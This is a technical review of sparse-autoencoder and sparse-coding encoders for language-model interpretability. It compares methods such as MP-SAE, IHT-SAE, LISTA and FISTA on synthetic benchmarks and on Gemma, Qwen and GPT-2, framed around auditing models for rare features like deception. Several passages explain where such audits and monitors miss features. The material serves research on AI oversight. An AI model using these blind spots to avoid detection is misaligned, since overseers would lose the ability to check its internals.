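People often worry that stronger encoders may find features that make no sense to people or that the language model does not use. To test the first concern, O'Neill and colleagues trained three encoders on activations from layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. Each encoder had 16,896 latents for 768-dimensional activations. One of them, a locally competitive algorithm (LCA), computes codes by repeated gradient steps, and it took 100 steps per batch in this test.

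They then picked 500 latents from each encoder. GPT-4o wrote an explanation of each latent from the ten tokens that activated it most, and a second copy of GPT-4o used the explanation to predict which new examples would activate it. The F1 score combines the share of predicted activations that were correct with the share of real activations that were predicted.

| Encoder | Reconstruction error | Active latents per token | Dead latents | Median F1 |
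|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% | about 0.6 |
| MLP | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% | 0.83 |
| LCA | 0.070 | 18.6 | none | about 0.6 |

The MLP's latents were clearly easier to explain, so a more complex encoder does not necessarily make features less interpretable. The LCA result is weaker evidence about repeated inference, because O'Neill and colleagues had not tuned LCA for data of this size, and the count of 18.6 leaves out the many tiny coefficients LCA produces.

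The F1 score measures how well an explanation predicts a latent's activity, but not whether the latent misses part of the feature it seems to represent. A latent that fires on only half the cases of deception can still score well if it does so predictably. The MLP also had twice as many dead latents as the SAE, which could matter in a search for rare features.

Researchers still disagree about whether the language model uses the features that a stronger encoder finds. Supporters of simple encoders argue that a powerful encoder might compute properties that the model never represented. O'Neill and colleagues reply that the activations come from many rounds of nonlinear computation, so there is little reason to restrict the encoder to one simple step. Vompa adds that transformers can provably carry out iterative sparse inference, but notes that nobody knows how far language models do so. If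 they do, an encoder limited to one projection could miss features that affect the model's behaviour.

### The cost of solving each input

According to the formulas of O'Neill and colleagues, one step of optimisation takes about as much computation as a complete pass through the SAE, so a hundred steps take about a hundred times as much. The MLP encoder in the GPT-2 test takes about six times as much as the SAE.

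*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* reports that, on a single graphics processor, the trained encoder handled about 1.8 million tokens per second and OMP about 13,000. A billion tokens would therefore take about nine minutes with the trained encoder and 21 hours with OMP. An auditor could accept 21 hours for a one-off search of stored text, but monitoring live traffic with OMP would require about 140 times as many processors as with the trained encoder.

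### Learned iterative encoders

A few repeated steps can correct some errors of a single pass. In the three-atom example with strengths 1 and 0.5, the first pass gave (0.75, 0, 0). Subtracting 0.75d₁ from the activation leaves a residual whose projections onto the three atoms are 0, 0.375 and −0.375. Adding these to the code and setting negative values to zero gives (0.75, 0.375, 0), so the encoder detects the second feature. Further steps approach the true code, (1, 0.5, 0).

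Gregor and LeCun (2010), in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, proposed training a network to make such corrections in a small, fixed number of steps. Their learned ISTA (LISTA) repeats the update

z ← soft(Wx + Sz, θ).

In ordinary ISTA, the dictionary determines the matrices W and S. LISTA learns both matrices and the thresholds θ from inputs paired with their LASSO codes. The matrix S allows an approximate form of explaining away.

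FISTA may need several dozen steps to produce accurate codes. Gregor and LeCun also trained an encoder based on coordinate descent, which updates one coefficient at a time. The encoder matched the accuracy of ordinary coordinate descent with a tenth of the computation.

LISTA achieves this speed by specialising in inputs like those in its training data. Gregor and LeCun warn that it need not approach the optimal code if run for more steps than it was trained for. *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (2026) cites research on the conditions LISTA's parameters must meet to work for all sparse codes. Specialisation is a particular risk in an audit, because a feature that occurs once in 10,000 activations contributes very little to the training loss. LISTA also learns to imitate the LASSO, so even a perfect copy would miss d₂ in example B.

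The size of S is another obstacle. With 16,384 latents, S has about 268 million entries, compared with 12.6 million in an ordinary encoder for 768-dimensional inputs. Gregor and LeCun suggest fixing many entries at zero or building S from smaller matrices.

Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders*, tried ways of relying less on a shared encoder, including some that optimise separately for each input. They report that this considerably reduced several known problems of SAEs. The problems they studied include absorption and dead latents. Their own compromise groups latents with similar directions to limit the computation needed for each input.

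### Adding refinement steps to an SAE

Vompa built a simpler iterative encoder, called IHT-SAE after iterative hard thresholding. It starts from a TopK code and computes the residual. It projects the residual onto the atoms, scales the projections by a learned step size, and adds them to the code, then again keeps only the k largest values. Because the corrections reuse the decoder's dictionary, the encoder doesn't need a separate matrix S.

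Vompa compared 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 refinement steps on synthetic activations with 1,024 features in 128 dimensions, with and without noise, for up to 49 active features. Zero steps is an ordinary TopK SAE. Vompa also ran MP-SAE with the same range of steps. It scored each method by the F1 for the support, which counts both misses and false alarms. Vompa reports that refinement recovered features beyond the limits of a single linear readout.

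MP-SAE adds at most one new atom per step, so the ideal number of steps equals the number of active features, which an auditor doesn't know. IHT-SAE can revise the whole code at every step, so its number of steps doesn't have to match the number of active features. But it still requires a value for k, the maximum number of latents it can keep.

Vompa also trained these encoders on activations from two real models, the language model Qwen3-4B and the image model CLIP, allowing at most 32 active latents. The table shows how much each model's loss rose when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the original activations. Lower values are better.

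| Encoder | Added loss, CLIP | Added loss, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.056 | 0.100 |
| IHT-SAE, 4 steps | 0.029 | 0.098 |
| IHT-SAE, 8 steps | 0.023 | 0.125 |
| IHT-SAE, 16 steps | 0.026 | 0.132 |
| MP-SAE, 32 steps | 0.020 | 0.041 |

On CLIP, all the iterative encoders cut the added loss by roughly half or more. On Qwen3-4B, four refinement steps made no clear difference and further steps made things worse, while MP-SAE cut the added loss by more than half. The 16-step IHT-SAE and the 32-step MP-SAE use the same amount of computation, so computation doesn't explain the difference between them. All five encoders explained about 99.9% of the variance in the Qwen3-4B activations, so this common measure of reconstruction did not reflect a threefold difference in added loss.

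Vompa attributes the result to coefficient sizes. In the language model, a few coefficients are extremely large, which favours greedy selection, as in example B, while those in CLIP are more even. But the true features aren't known for either model, so we can't use the added loss to confirm that MP-SAE found the right ones.

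## Is the encoder at fault, or the dictionary?

Vompa trained a new dictionary with each encoder, so MP-SAE's advantage on Qwen3-4B could come from better inference, a better dictionary or both. To separate the two, researchers freeze a trained SAE's dictionary, replace only the encoder and check whether the codes improve. If they do, the old encoder was at fault, but if not, either the new method is also poor or the dictionary lacks the right atoms. The experiment therefore needs a control in which the new method uses the true dictionary. This is possible only with synthetic data, because nobody knows a language model's true dictionary.

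### Feature combinations missing from the training data

Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran this experiment with the control. In their main tests, each synthetic activation contains ten features with random directions and strengths between 0 and 1. One feature is the target, and the task is to tell whether its strength exceeds 0.5. The target appears only with features from the first half of the list in the training data, and only with features from the second half in the test data. Every feature appears in training, so only the combinations are new. An auditor faces a similar problem when a dangerous feature appears in a context missing from the SAE's training data.

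A small version has three features in two dimensions. The training data pair the first feature with the second and the second with the third. The test data pair the first with the third. Sparse coding recovers all three pairs, but an SAE gets the new pair wrong, even when trained on the true codes. Adding a hidden layer to the encoder makes recovery of the familiar pairs nearly perfect, but the SAE still encodes every activation from the new pair as one of the familiar pairs. The more powerful encoder closed the amortisation gap only for combinations in the training data.

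Linear probes have a similar weakness. Barin-Pacela and colleagues derive how accurate a linear classifier will be on the new pair if it is perfect on the familiar ones. If the three directions are 120 degrees apart and the first is twice as long as the others, their formula gives 75%. All the errors are misses, so the classifier catches only half the cases in which the target exceeds 0.5. To ignore the second feature, the classifier must use a direction perpendicular to it. That direction overlaps negatively with the third feature, so the third feature lowers the target's score whenever it is present.

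### What happened when only the encoder changed

With the true dictionary, FISTA's codes had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the true features on familiar combinations and at least 0.83 on new ones, at every size from 50 to 10,000 features. A simple classifier trained on these codes predicted the target correctly for about 97% of the new combinations, so the information was present in the activations and FISTA could extract it.

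The table compares this control with learned dictionaries. Classical dictionary learning here alternates between computing codes with FISTA and updating the dictionary. Its figures are for the smaller sizes, where it worked well.

| Dictionary | Inference | Correlation with the true features |
|---|---|---|
| True | FISTA | 0.95 or more |
| From classical dictionary learning | FISTA | about 0.75 to 0.95 |
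| From an SAE | The SAE's own encoder | about 0.15 to 0.4 |
| From an SAE | FISTA, starting from zero | about 0.15 to 0.4 |
| From an SAE | FISTA, starting from the SAE's code | about 0.15 to 0.4 |

Replacing the encoder made little difference. FISTA's starting point made no difference after 100 iterations, because the LASSO objective is convex and both runs reached the same solution.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tested two simpler explanations. FISTA had used a penalty 1,000 times the one in SAE training, so they tried penalties from 0.001 to 2. The best setting gave modest gains for some SAEs. With 5,000 features, for example, it gave an increase from 0.25 to 0.4, about a fifth of the gap to the true dictionary. Correcting the atoms' lengths had no effect, so the error was in their directions.

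TopK was an exception at small sizes. With 100 features, its dictionary's atoms had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true directions, and about 90% of them were close matches. FISTA with this dictionary scored about 0.87 on new combinations, but only about half of the latents that TopK's own encoder activated were correct. Here the dictionary was good and the encoder caused most of the errors, so replacing the encoder was worthwhile.

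With 5,000 features, the dictionaries were much worse. Neither the SAEs nor classical dictionary learning found the right directions, with typical cosine similarities of 0.2 to 0.35. Each activation contained ten features, but the ReLU SAE activated about 120 latents and the JumpReLU SAE about 300, of which fewer than 1% were correct. TopK activated the right number of latents, but only 3% were correct. These percentages can't separate encoder errors from dictionary errors, because a latent whose atom matches no true feature is wrong whenever it fires.

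Barin-Pacela and colleagues have published two different diagnoses. In the abstract in the conference proceedings, they blame the encoder and state that solving each input separately substantially improves results on new combinations, even with an SAE's dictionary. In the updated full text, they blame the dictionary and state that replacing the encoder with per-input solving does not close the gap, although an appendix still describes consistent improvements. The measurements are compatible with a small gain from better inference and a much larger one from a better dictionary, except for TopK at small sizes.

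### Did classical dictionary learning fail for lack of data?

Classical dictionary learning did well up to about 500 to 1,000 features. With up to 500, a classifier trained on its codes classified about 92% of the new combinations correctly, compared with 83% for a linear probe. With 10,000 features, the correlation between its codes and the true features fell to about 0.3. Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that learning large dictionaries is the main unsolved problem.

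However, the experiments used 5,000 training activations regardless of the number of features. With ten features in each activation, an average feature appeared about 100 times when there were 500 features, but only five times when there were 10,000. In a separate test with 100 features, classical dictionary learning scored about 0.5 when each feature appeared about ten times and 0.98 when each appeared about 100 times. A shortage of examples could therefore explain much of the failure at 10,000 features. Language models can supply far more data, though a rare feature may still appear only a few times in a large sample.

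More training data did not fix the SAEs. In the same 100-feature test, Barin-Pacela and colleagues increased the training set from 100 to 100,000 activations. The ReLU and TopK SAEs levelled off at correlations of 0.35 to 0.45, and the JumpReLU SAE fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1.

The ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs may have been weak examples of their types. In the smaller experiments they activated about 90% of their latents, although only ten features were present. An analyst would normally reject such an SAE as not sparse and retrain it with a stronger penalty. The results are therefore better evidence about these SAEs than about the best a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE can achieve.

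### The test on Gemma-2-2B

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also compared the methods on Gemma-2-2B, an open language model from Google. They learned dictionaries of 16,384 atoms for activations from layer 12, then trained a classifier on each method's codes for eight text-classification datasets.

| Method | Mean test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Classical dictionary learning with FISTA | 95.79% |
| Linear probe | 95.62% |
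| TopK SAE | 94.63% |

Sparse coding beat the TopK SAE on all eight datasets and the linear probe on six. Its mean advantage over the probe was only 0.17 percentage points. It led the probe by the same margin on Pythia-70M, where it scored 92.38% and the SAE and the probe both scored 92.21%.

The sparse coding method and the SAE differed in both encoder and dictionary, so these results do not show which is at fault. The experiments also did not test new combinations of features. Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out that no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts from natural text, and they claim only that solving each input separately is practical at this size and that the methods rank as they did on synthetic data. The classifier can also combine many latents, so high accuracy does not imply that any single latent detects the concept, which an auditor who watches one latent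 would need to know.

### Lower reconstruction error is not better recovery

In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, switching the encoder to OMP cut reconstruction error by 15 to 25%. This is consistent with Barin-Pacela and colleagues' finding that a new encoder hardly helps, because they measured how well the codes matched the true features, not how well they reconstructed the activations.

OMP's least-squares refits give it a built-in advantage on reconstruction. Bal found that adjusting only the coefficients of a TopK SAE cut its error by 65% while the same latents stayed active. Error could therefore fall by 15 to 25% without any change in which features the encoder reports. The Expander SAE's encoder is also simpler than usual, because it reuses the dictionary's transpose instead of learning separate weights, so OMP might gain less over an ordinary SAE encoder.

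Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that reconstruction improved while recovery of the true features got worse. With 5,000 features, they kept each SAE's active latents and recomputed the coefficients by least squares, which gives the lowest possible reconstruction error for a fixed set of latents. The codes' correlation with the true features fell. When most of the active latents are wrong, least squares gives them whatever strengths best reproduce the activation.

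A similar conflict appeared on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark with about 16,000 features, some of them correlated or arranged in hierarchies. In *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, one of the benchmark's developers describes letting Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 search for better SAE designs. One successful change added a few LISTA-style refinement steps to the encoder. With more than three steps, the SAE explained more variance but tracked the true features less well. The developer suspects that extra steps let the SAE use correlations and interference to improve its fit.

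In a simple case of absorption, better inference can hide a feature. Suppose a general feature has direction g and a more specific one has direction s, perpendicular to g. The dictionary contains g and the blend (g + s)/√2, but not s alone. When both features are present with strength one, the activation is g + s, which is √2 times the blend. OMP, basis pursuit and the LASSO all use only the blend, so the general latent is inactive. Projecting the activation onto g gives a score of 1, so a simple threshold encoder could detect the general feature. These three methods reconstruct the activation better than the threshold encoder because they leave out g, which the blend already contains.

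Sun and colleagues nevertheless report that relying less on a shared encoder reduced several faults, including absorption and feature splitting, in which several latents divide up one concept. They also found that making codes sparser usually worsened several faults at once, and they attribute these trade-offs to amortised inference.

These faults are indirect signs of poor recovery, and reducing them does not show that the remaining latents match the model's features. Other evidence from language models is less favourable. Vafaii and colleagues call the results of iterative inference there mixed. In *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, the refinement that helped on synthetic data seemed to break the SAE on language models at its original step size. With smaller steps, the developer could not distinguish any benefit from noise.

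### How training puts errors into the dictionary

A frozen-dictionary test measures how well a new encoder can use a dictionary that has already been trained. It does not measure how much the original encoder may have damaged that dictionary during training, when each wrongly activated latent pulls its atom towards a feature it should not represent. Even if the test shows that the dictionary is at fault, the original encoder may have caused the fault.

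The dictionary can also be wrong when the encoder is perfect. Suppose an SAE has a latent for feature 1 but none for feature 2, which is present in half the texts that contain feature 1 and rarely appears elsewhere. Both features have strength one, and their directions d₁ and d₂ are perpendicular. If the latent fires exactly when feature 1 is present, the atom that minimises squared error is the average of those activations, d₁ + 0.5d₂. Its cosine similarity with d₁ is only 0.89.

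Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso call this mixing of correlated features *feature hedging*. It arises because an SAE with too few latents can reduce its error by letting one atom represent part of a missing feature. SAEs for language models are likely to have this problem, since nobody knows how many features a model has, and there may be far more features than latents.

Hedging can also make an encoder swap harmful, because the swap discards any corrections the encoder's separate weights had learned. In this example, a trained encoder could use a direction parallel to d₁ and stay inactive when feature 2 appears alone. OMP and FISTA compute their scores from the dictionary's atoms. When feature 2 appears alone, the mixed atom scores 0.45, so these methods would report feature 1 unless another atom explained the activation better.

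The SynthSAEBench results suggest that encoders learn such corrections. The SAEs had 4,096 latents for about 16,000 features, so most features had no latent of their own. Claude's changes raised the F1 score for detecting features from 0.88 to 0.97, matching a logistic regression probe. But the average cosine similarity between the learned atoms and the true directions rose only from 0.78 to 0.84. When the developer trained a decoder directly on the true feature activations, in effect giving it a perfect encoder, the similarity reached only about 0.87. The latents could therefore fire at nearly the right times even though their atoms were noticeably wrong.

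A commenter on the post described another correction for the same benchmark, applied after the encoder has run. It temporarily removes each active latent from the reconstruction and projects the resulting error onto that latent's atom. If the projection is small, the latent is switched off permanently. The commenter reported an F1 score of 0.989. This check can remove false positives, but it cannot recover a latent that the encoder left inactive. Neither the commenter nor the developer had confirmed these gains on language models, and the developer suspected that some of the improvements were specific to this benchmark.

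### What a wrong L0 does to the atoms

An SAE can also learn mixed atoms when it has enough latents but is limited to using too few at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso study this problem in *Sparse but Wrong*. In a small example, two perpendicular features each have strength one, and three cases are equally common: only feature 1 is present, only feature 2 is present, or both are. A TopK SAE has two latents but can activate only one per input.

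With the correct atoms, d₁ and d₂, the SAE reconstructs the input perfectly when only one feature is present, but leaves out one feature when both are. Its average squared error is 0.33. Keeping d₁ and tilting the other atom to 0.53d₁ + 0.85d₂ lowers the average error to 0.13. Training that minimises reconstruction error therefore pushes the SAE towards the wrong dictionary.

A better encoder cannot fully correct for a tilted dictionary. If an auditor keeps that dictionary but allows two active atoms, the exact code for an input with both features gives feature 1 a strength of 0.38 instead of 1, because the tilted atom already contains part of feature 1. An alarm with a threshold of 0.5 would miss the feature even though the reconstruction is perfect.

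An L0 that is too high causes a different problem. If the SAE can always activate two latents, the correct atoms give zero error, but so does any other pair whose non-negative combinations can produce all three activations. For instance, each atom could point 20 degrees outside the right angle between d₁ and d₂. Training on reconstruction error therefore doesn't favor the true directions. This could have contributed to the poor dictionaries of the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs that activated 90% of their latents.

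In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues reach a related conclusion by analyzing SAE training mathematically. Standard SAEs generally fail to recover the true features unless those features are extremely sparse. Some features shrink and others vanish from the learned representation. As a remedy, they propose changing the weighting in the training objective. Replacing the encoder would not change that weighting.

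### Training better dictionaries

Improving inference during training may help more than replacing the encoder afterwards. Vafaii and colleagues built BeFOND, a sparse coding model that has no encoder and infers each code by repeated updates, both in training and in use. It also uses a different rule for updating the dictionary. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a BeFOND dictionary with about 524,000 latents matched the pretrained JumpReLU SAEs in a test of single-concept detection after training on about 6 million tokens, compared with 8 billion for the SAEs. Because BeFOND changes both inference and learning, we can't tell from this comparison alone how much each contributed to the gain.

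An analyst could also use a trained SAE as the starting point for classical dictionary learning. With 100 features, Barin-Pacela and colleagues started from a TopK dictionary that scored 0.87 with FISTA, and five rounds of updates raised the score to 0.94. A dictionary of random atoms needed about 50 rounds to reach the same score. With 5,000 or more features, the TopK start lost its advantage, and neither starting point led to a good dictionary.

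In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) try to make SAE training more repeatable. They call an SAE identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data give nearly the same dictionary and codes, apart from the order and signs of the atoms. Ordinary SAEs often fail this test, so an auditor who finds a suspicious latent in one SAE may find no equivalent in another trained on the same activations.

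The codes can be unstable even when the dictionary is stable. Nelson and colleagues prove that, for some dictionaries, given any sparse encoder there is another with the same reconstruction accuracy that activates different latents on some inputs. Two auditors using the same dictionary could therefore achieve the same accuracy and still disagree about which features are present.

Nelson and colleagues name three obstacles to identifiability. With non-negative codes, an SAE tends to learn two opposite atoms for one axis, which gives the dictionary a coherence close to one. The rest of the dictionary may also violate RIP, and a nearly linear encoder may be too simple to find the best codes. Their identifiable SAE allows negative coefficients, as in AbsTopK, and changes how training shapes the dictionary and the encoder. Both versions of this SAE reconstructed activations better than standard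 TopK SAEs and gave more consistent results across training runs.

Their method also makes RIP easier to check, by testing only groups of atoms that occur in practice. This approximate version pools the active atoms of two activations and requires the dictionary to nearly preserve the length of every code that uses only those atoms. With 32 active latents per activation, each check involves at most 64 atoms. Nelson and colleagues prove that this condition makes the codes nearly identifiable if feature combinations vary enough. If two features always appear together, for example, the theory gives no way to separate them.

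This approach has limits for an audit of rare features. The approximate condition covers only the activation distribution the analyst defines it on, and a finite sample may contain no example of the combination that matters. Repeated training runs can also consistently learn the wrong atoms. In the hedging example, d₁ + 0.5d₂ is the single best atom for that latent, so every successful run would learn the same mixture of two features.

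## Does a trained greedy encoder find better features?

An encoder shapes the dictionary during training, so swapping encoders on a finished dictionary can't show which features a greedy encoder would have learned. The matching pursuit SAE (MP-SAE) uses a greedy encoder from the first training step. Its developers report that it finds features other SAEs miss, but most later tests on language models and on synthetic data with many features contradict this.

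### How the encoder works

An MP-SAE has a dictionary and sometimes an offset, but no separate encoder weights. After subtracting any offset, the encoder runs non-negative matching pursuit. At each step, it takes the atom with the largest projection and subtracts that projection from the residual. If it picks an atom more than once, it adds the coefficients. It stops after a fixed number of steps or when the residual is small enough. Training adjusts the atoms to minimize the length of the final residual.

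Unlike OMP, MP-SAE never refits earlier coefficients. Suppose two atoms have a cosine similarity of 0.6 and the activation is d₁ + 0.8d₂. Their inner products with the activation are 1.48 and 1.4, so MP-SAE picks d₁ with a coefficient of 1.48 and then d₂ with a coefficient of 0.512. The first coefficient is too high and the second too low. Correcting the first would take a negative step, which the encoder doesn't allow. OMP picks the same two atoms, and its refit gives the exact code, (1, 0.8). In a large dictionary, MP-SAE would next pick whichever other atom best matched the remaining error, although no other feature is present.

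After each step, MP-SAE's residual is perpendicular to the atom just chosen, whereas OMP's is perpendicular to every atom chosen so far. In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) observed that MP-SAE's residuals often end up nearly perpendicular to all the chosen atoms anyway.

### The case for greedy selection

The developers' argument starts from hierarchies of concepts, such as "animal", "dog" and "golden retriever". Earlier research on language models found that a general concept's direction tends to be perpendicular to the directions of the specific concepts below it, while the directions of concepts at the same level can overlap. The developers call this conditional orthogonality. Formally, dᵢ·dⱼ = 0 whenever atoms i and j belong to different levels, with no restriction on atoms at the same level.

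A one-pass encoder works best when all atoms are nearly perpendicular, because every overlap adds interference. Training therefore favours dictionaries without similar atoms, even if the model's features are similar. A greedy encoder can handle similar atoms, because subtracting one atom's contribution also lowers the scores of the atoms similar to it.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* tests this on a synthetic tree of 20 concepts in 20 dimensions. Eleven concepts are top-level, and three of those have three children each. A child can be present only when its parent is, and only one child can be present at a time. The experiment varies the cosine similarity between concepts at the same level.

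| Similarity within a level | ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs | MP-SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Child atoms absorb part of the parent | Recovers the atoms and codes exactly |
| 0.3 | Same fault | Recovers the codes exactly |
| 0.6 | Same fault, with some of the similarity captured | Keeps the hierarchy and captures part of the similarity |
| 0.9 | Poor recovery | Keeps the hierarchy but loses the similarity |

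A Matryoshka SAE must reconstruct the activation from its first few latents alone as well as from the full set, which encourages the early latents to represent general concepts. In the same tests, it sometimes avoided absorption, but it made sibling atoms point away from each other.

The tree is an easy test for a greedy method. It has as many dimensions as concepts, so it contains no superposition, and at zero similarity all the atoms are perpendicular. The stopping rules also differed. The other SAEs had to match the tree's average of 1.36 active concepts, while MP-SAE could continue until the residual was almost zero. Saving a latent by merging a parent with its child therefore helped MP-SAE less.

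Costa and colleagues also trained SAEs directly on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. With 1,000 atoms, MP-SAE reconstructed the images better than four one-pass SAEs at every sparsity level they tried. It tended to select atoms resembling whole digits first and then add pen strokes. The atoms in its dictionary overlapped more than those in the other dictionaries, but the atoms it selected for any one image overlapped less.

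Both patterns follow partly from the selection rule. A greedy encoder takes the largest projection first, so it starts with atoms that cover much of the image. It also avoids atoms similar to those it has just subtracted. The results confirm that the encoder behaves as intended, but MNIST has no list of true features to compare with the atoms.

On four image models, MP-SAE again gave better reconstructions at equal sparsity. The developers then trained SAEs on models that place images and captions in one shared space. Most latents of standard SAEs responded to only images or only text, while many MP-SAE latents responded to both. The developers suggest that the early steps remove what is specific to images or text, which lets later steps find shared concepts. Such latents would help an auditor who wants one latent for a dangerous concept in either form. But a latent that fits leftover error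 from both kinds of input would also respond to both, so an auditor would also need to check that the images and captions activating a latent have the same meaning.

MP-SAE also lets an analyst allow more active latents without retraining, because each extra step lowers the reconstruction error or leaves it unchanged. The error of a TopK SAE can rise when an analyst allows more latents than in training. The developers found the same contrast on a small language model trained on children's stories, but they describe their language experiments as preliminary and caution that they did not intend MP-SAE as a generally superior design.

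### Results on language models

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) cites Chanin's earlier comparison of MP-SAEs with BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs of the same size, at about 85 and 265 active latents per token. Chanin trained the MP-SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, each with about 32,000 latents and 300 million training tokens.

The MP-SAEs explained more of the activations' variance at both sparsity levels, and none had dead latents. But they did worse on sparse probing, which measures how well a classifier can detect a concept from only a few latents. They also had much more absorption, which the results on the synthetic tree had suggested they would avoid. Training the main versions took about 24 hours, compared with about two for an ordinary SAE, because the greedy encoder takes many steps per token. Chanin trained only a few MP-SAEs on one model and does not consider the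 analysis rigorous.

*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate check on two small language models, with three training runs per setting. The table gives the average AUROC over 113 text-classification tasks for classifiers that used five latents.

| Latents | Active latents | Pythia-160M, MP-SAE | Pythia-160M, TopK | GPT-2 Small, MP-SAE | GPT-2 Small, TopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
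| 3,072 | 32 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| 6,144 | 64 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| 12,288 | 128 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

TopK and MP-SAE performed similarly at the smallest size, but TopK improved with more latents and MP-SAE got worse. Part of this decline may come from a mismatch between training and use. Choi and colleagues trained MP-SAE with only 10 or 32 greedy steps, then ran it for longer in use until it reached the target number of active latents. The mismatch can't be the whole explanation, because one of Chanin's MP-SAEs used 85 steps in both training and use and still did worse than the standard SAEs on probing.

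MP-SAE did well on image models in the same study. With 12,288 latents on CLIP, it had the best probing score of all seven methods when the classifier used five latents, and the second-best when it used one.

The MP-SAE atoms were also fairly repeatable. Averaged over two image and two language models, matched atoms from separate training runs had a cosine similarity of 0.82, compared with 0.73 for TopK. But the coefficients of those matched atoms correlated at only 0.49, compared with 0.69 for TopK. Two auditors could therefore train MP-SAEs with similar atoms for a feature and still disagree about when it is present. About a quarter of the MP-SAE atoms were dead or near-duplicates, and duplicates can inflate the cosine similarity.

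### SynthSAEBench

The language-model tests can't show which atoms are correct, but the true features in SynthSAEBench are known. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 present at a time. A typical feature has an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour. Some features are much more common than others, and 10,880 of the 16,384 form 128 trees, in which a more specific feature can appear only with its parent.

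Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five kinds of SAE on 200 million synthetic activations, with five runs per setting. Each SAE had 4,096 latents, a quarter as many as there were true features. They matched each latent with the true feature closest to its atom and measured how well the latent detected that feature. Precision is the share of a latent's activations that are correct, recall is the share of the feature's occurrences that it catches, and F1 combines the two.

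| Method | Reconstruction | Match with the true features |
|---|---|---|
| MP-SAE | Best | Poor detection and poor atom directions |
| Matryoshka | Poor | Best of the SAEs, with F1 up to about 0.88 |
| BatchTopK and JumpReLU | Intermediate | Intermediate, and close to each other |
| Supervised linear probes | Do not reconstruct | Mean F1 of 0.974 |

The probes had important advantages because they were trained on labels for each feature, used thresholds chosen to maximise F1, and covered only the 4,096 most common features. Their results still show that the activations contained the information and that a single projection per feature could extract most of it. The SAEs' lower scores therefore do not prove that the benchmark requires a more complex encoder.

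Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also varied L0 from 15 to 45. Higher values raised recall but lowered precision. An auditor who allows more active latents would miss fewer occurrences of a feature but get more false alarms. No setting gave an SAE near-perfect F1, even when L0 was close to the true average of 34 active features.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then varied the number of dimensions between 256 and 1,536 while keeping the number of features fixed. Fewer dimensions force more overlap between features. As overlap grew, the other SAEs reconstructed the activations less well. MP-SAE reconstructed them better, but its atoms and its detection of the true features got worse. They conclude that MP-SAE was fitting interference.

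The ranking stayed the same with deeper trees, even though MP-SAE was designed with hierarchy in mind. However, the benchmark gives sibling features nearly perpendicular directions, so it does not test the other half of the argument for MP-SAE, which concerns similar features at the same level.

### How a greedy encoder fits interference

A greedy encoder can reduce the error even when its atoms have nothing to do with the activation. Among 4,096 random atoms in 768 dimensions, the best match for an unrelated vector has a cosine similarity of about 0.13 with it, so subtracting the projection removes about 1.7% of the vector's squared length. In 256 dimensions, the similarity is about 0.23 and the reduction about 5%. By a rough calculation, 25 greedy steps remove about a quarter of the squared length in 768 dimensions and more than half in 256, even though none of the chosen atoms represents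 a real feature.

This helps to explain why MP-SAE's reconstruction improved as the number of dimensions fell. With four times as many features as latents, many features have no atom, so they remain in the residual after the encoder has found the others. MP-SAE can then approximate them with unrelated atoms, choosing each one to reduce the error left by the previous ones. A one-pass encoder also makes chance matches, but it chooses all its atoms from the original activation, so it can't correct for the remaining error. Training rewards the better fit, so it can produce MP-SAE atoms that are good at approximating residuals instead of accurate feature directions.

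This failure can occur even when an SAE has enough latents. Choi and colleagues gave each SAE as many latents as there were features. They generated a million 768-dimensional activations, each containing about 60 independent features. MP-SAE took 60 steps. The table gives the average correlation between the codes and the true features.

| Features | Most common versus rarest feature | MP-SAE | TopK | ReLU |
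|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | Equally common | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| 6,144 | Equally common | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| 9,216 | Equally common | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| 3,072 | About 55 times as common | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| 3,072 | About 160 times as common | 0.12 | 0.72 | 0.56 |

MP-SAE was the best of these three methods in the easier settings but failed abruptly in the harder ones. In the last row, even the rarest feature appeared about 6,000 times in the training data, so a shortage of examples probably doesn't explain the failure. With 12,288 equally common features, MP-SAE explained 57% of the variance, more than any of the other five existing SAE types in the study, but its codes had a correlation of only 0.02 with the true features.

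Iterative inference alone doesn't cause this collapse. Choi and colleagues' own method computes every code with FISTA during training, refits the coefficients and discourages similar atoms from firing together. Its codes correlated at 0.90 or higher with the true features in all 16 settings. Because the comparison changes several parts of training at once, we can't tell from it which part prevented the collapse.

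### Weighing the two sides

Most of the evidence for MP-SAE comes from images and small synthetic problems, while most of the evidence against it comes from language models and larger synthetic problems. Greedy selection may work better on image activations, or the image tests may be less demanding. The probing results on Gemma, Pythia and GPT-2 are more relevant to an audit of a language model than the results on CLIP.

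The choice of metric matters even more. MP-SAE usually wins on reconstruction, even in settings where it recovers almost none of the true features, so for this encoder in particular, good reconstruction is weak evidence of better features. Vompa's result on Qwen3-4B is stronger evidence because it is based on the effect on the language model's predictions, but it doesn't show that the latents match the model's features. Probing is closer to what an auditor needs, although it covers only concepts that researchers have labels for.

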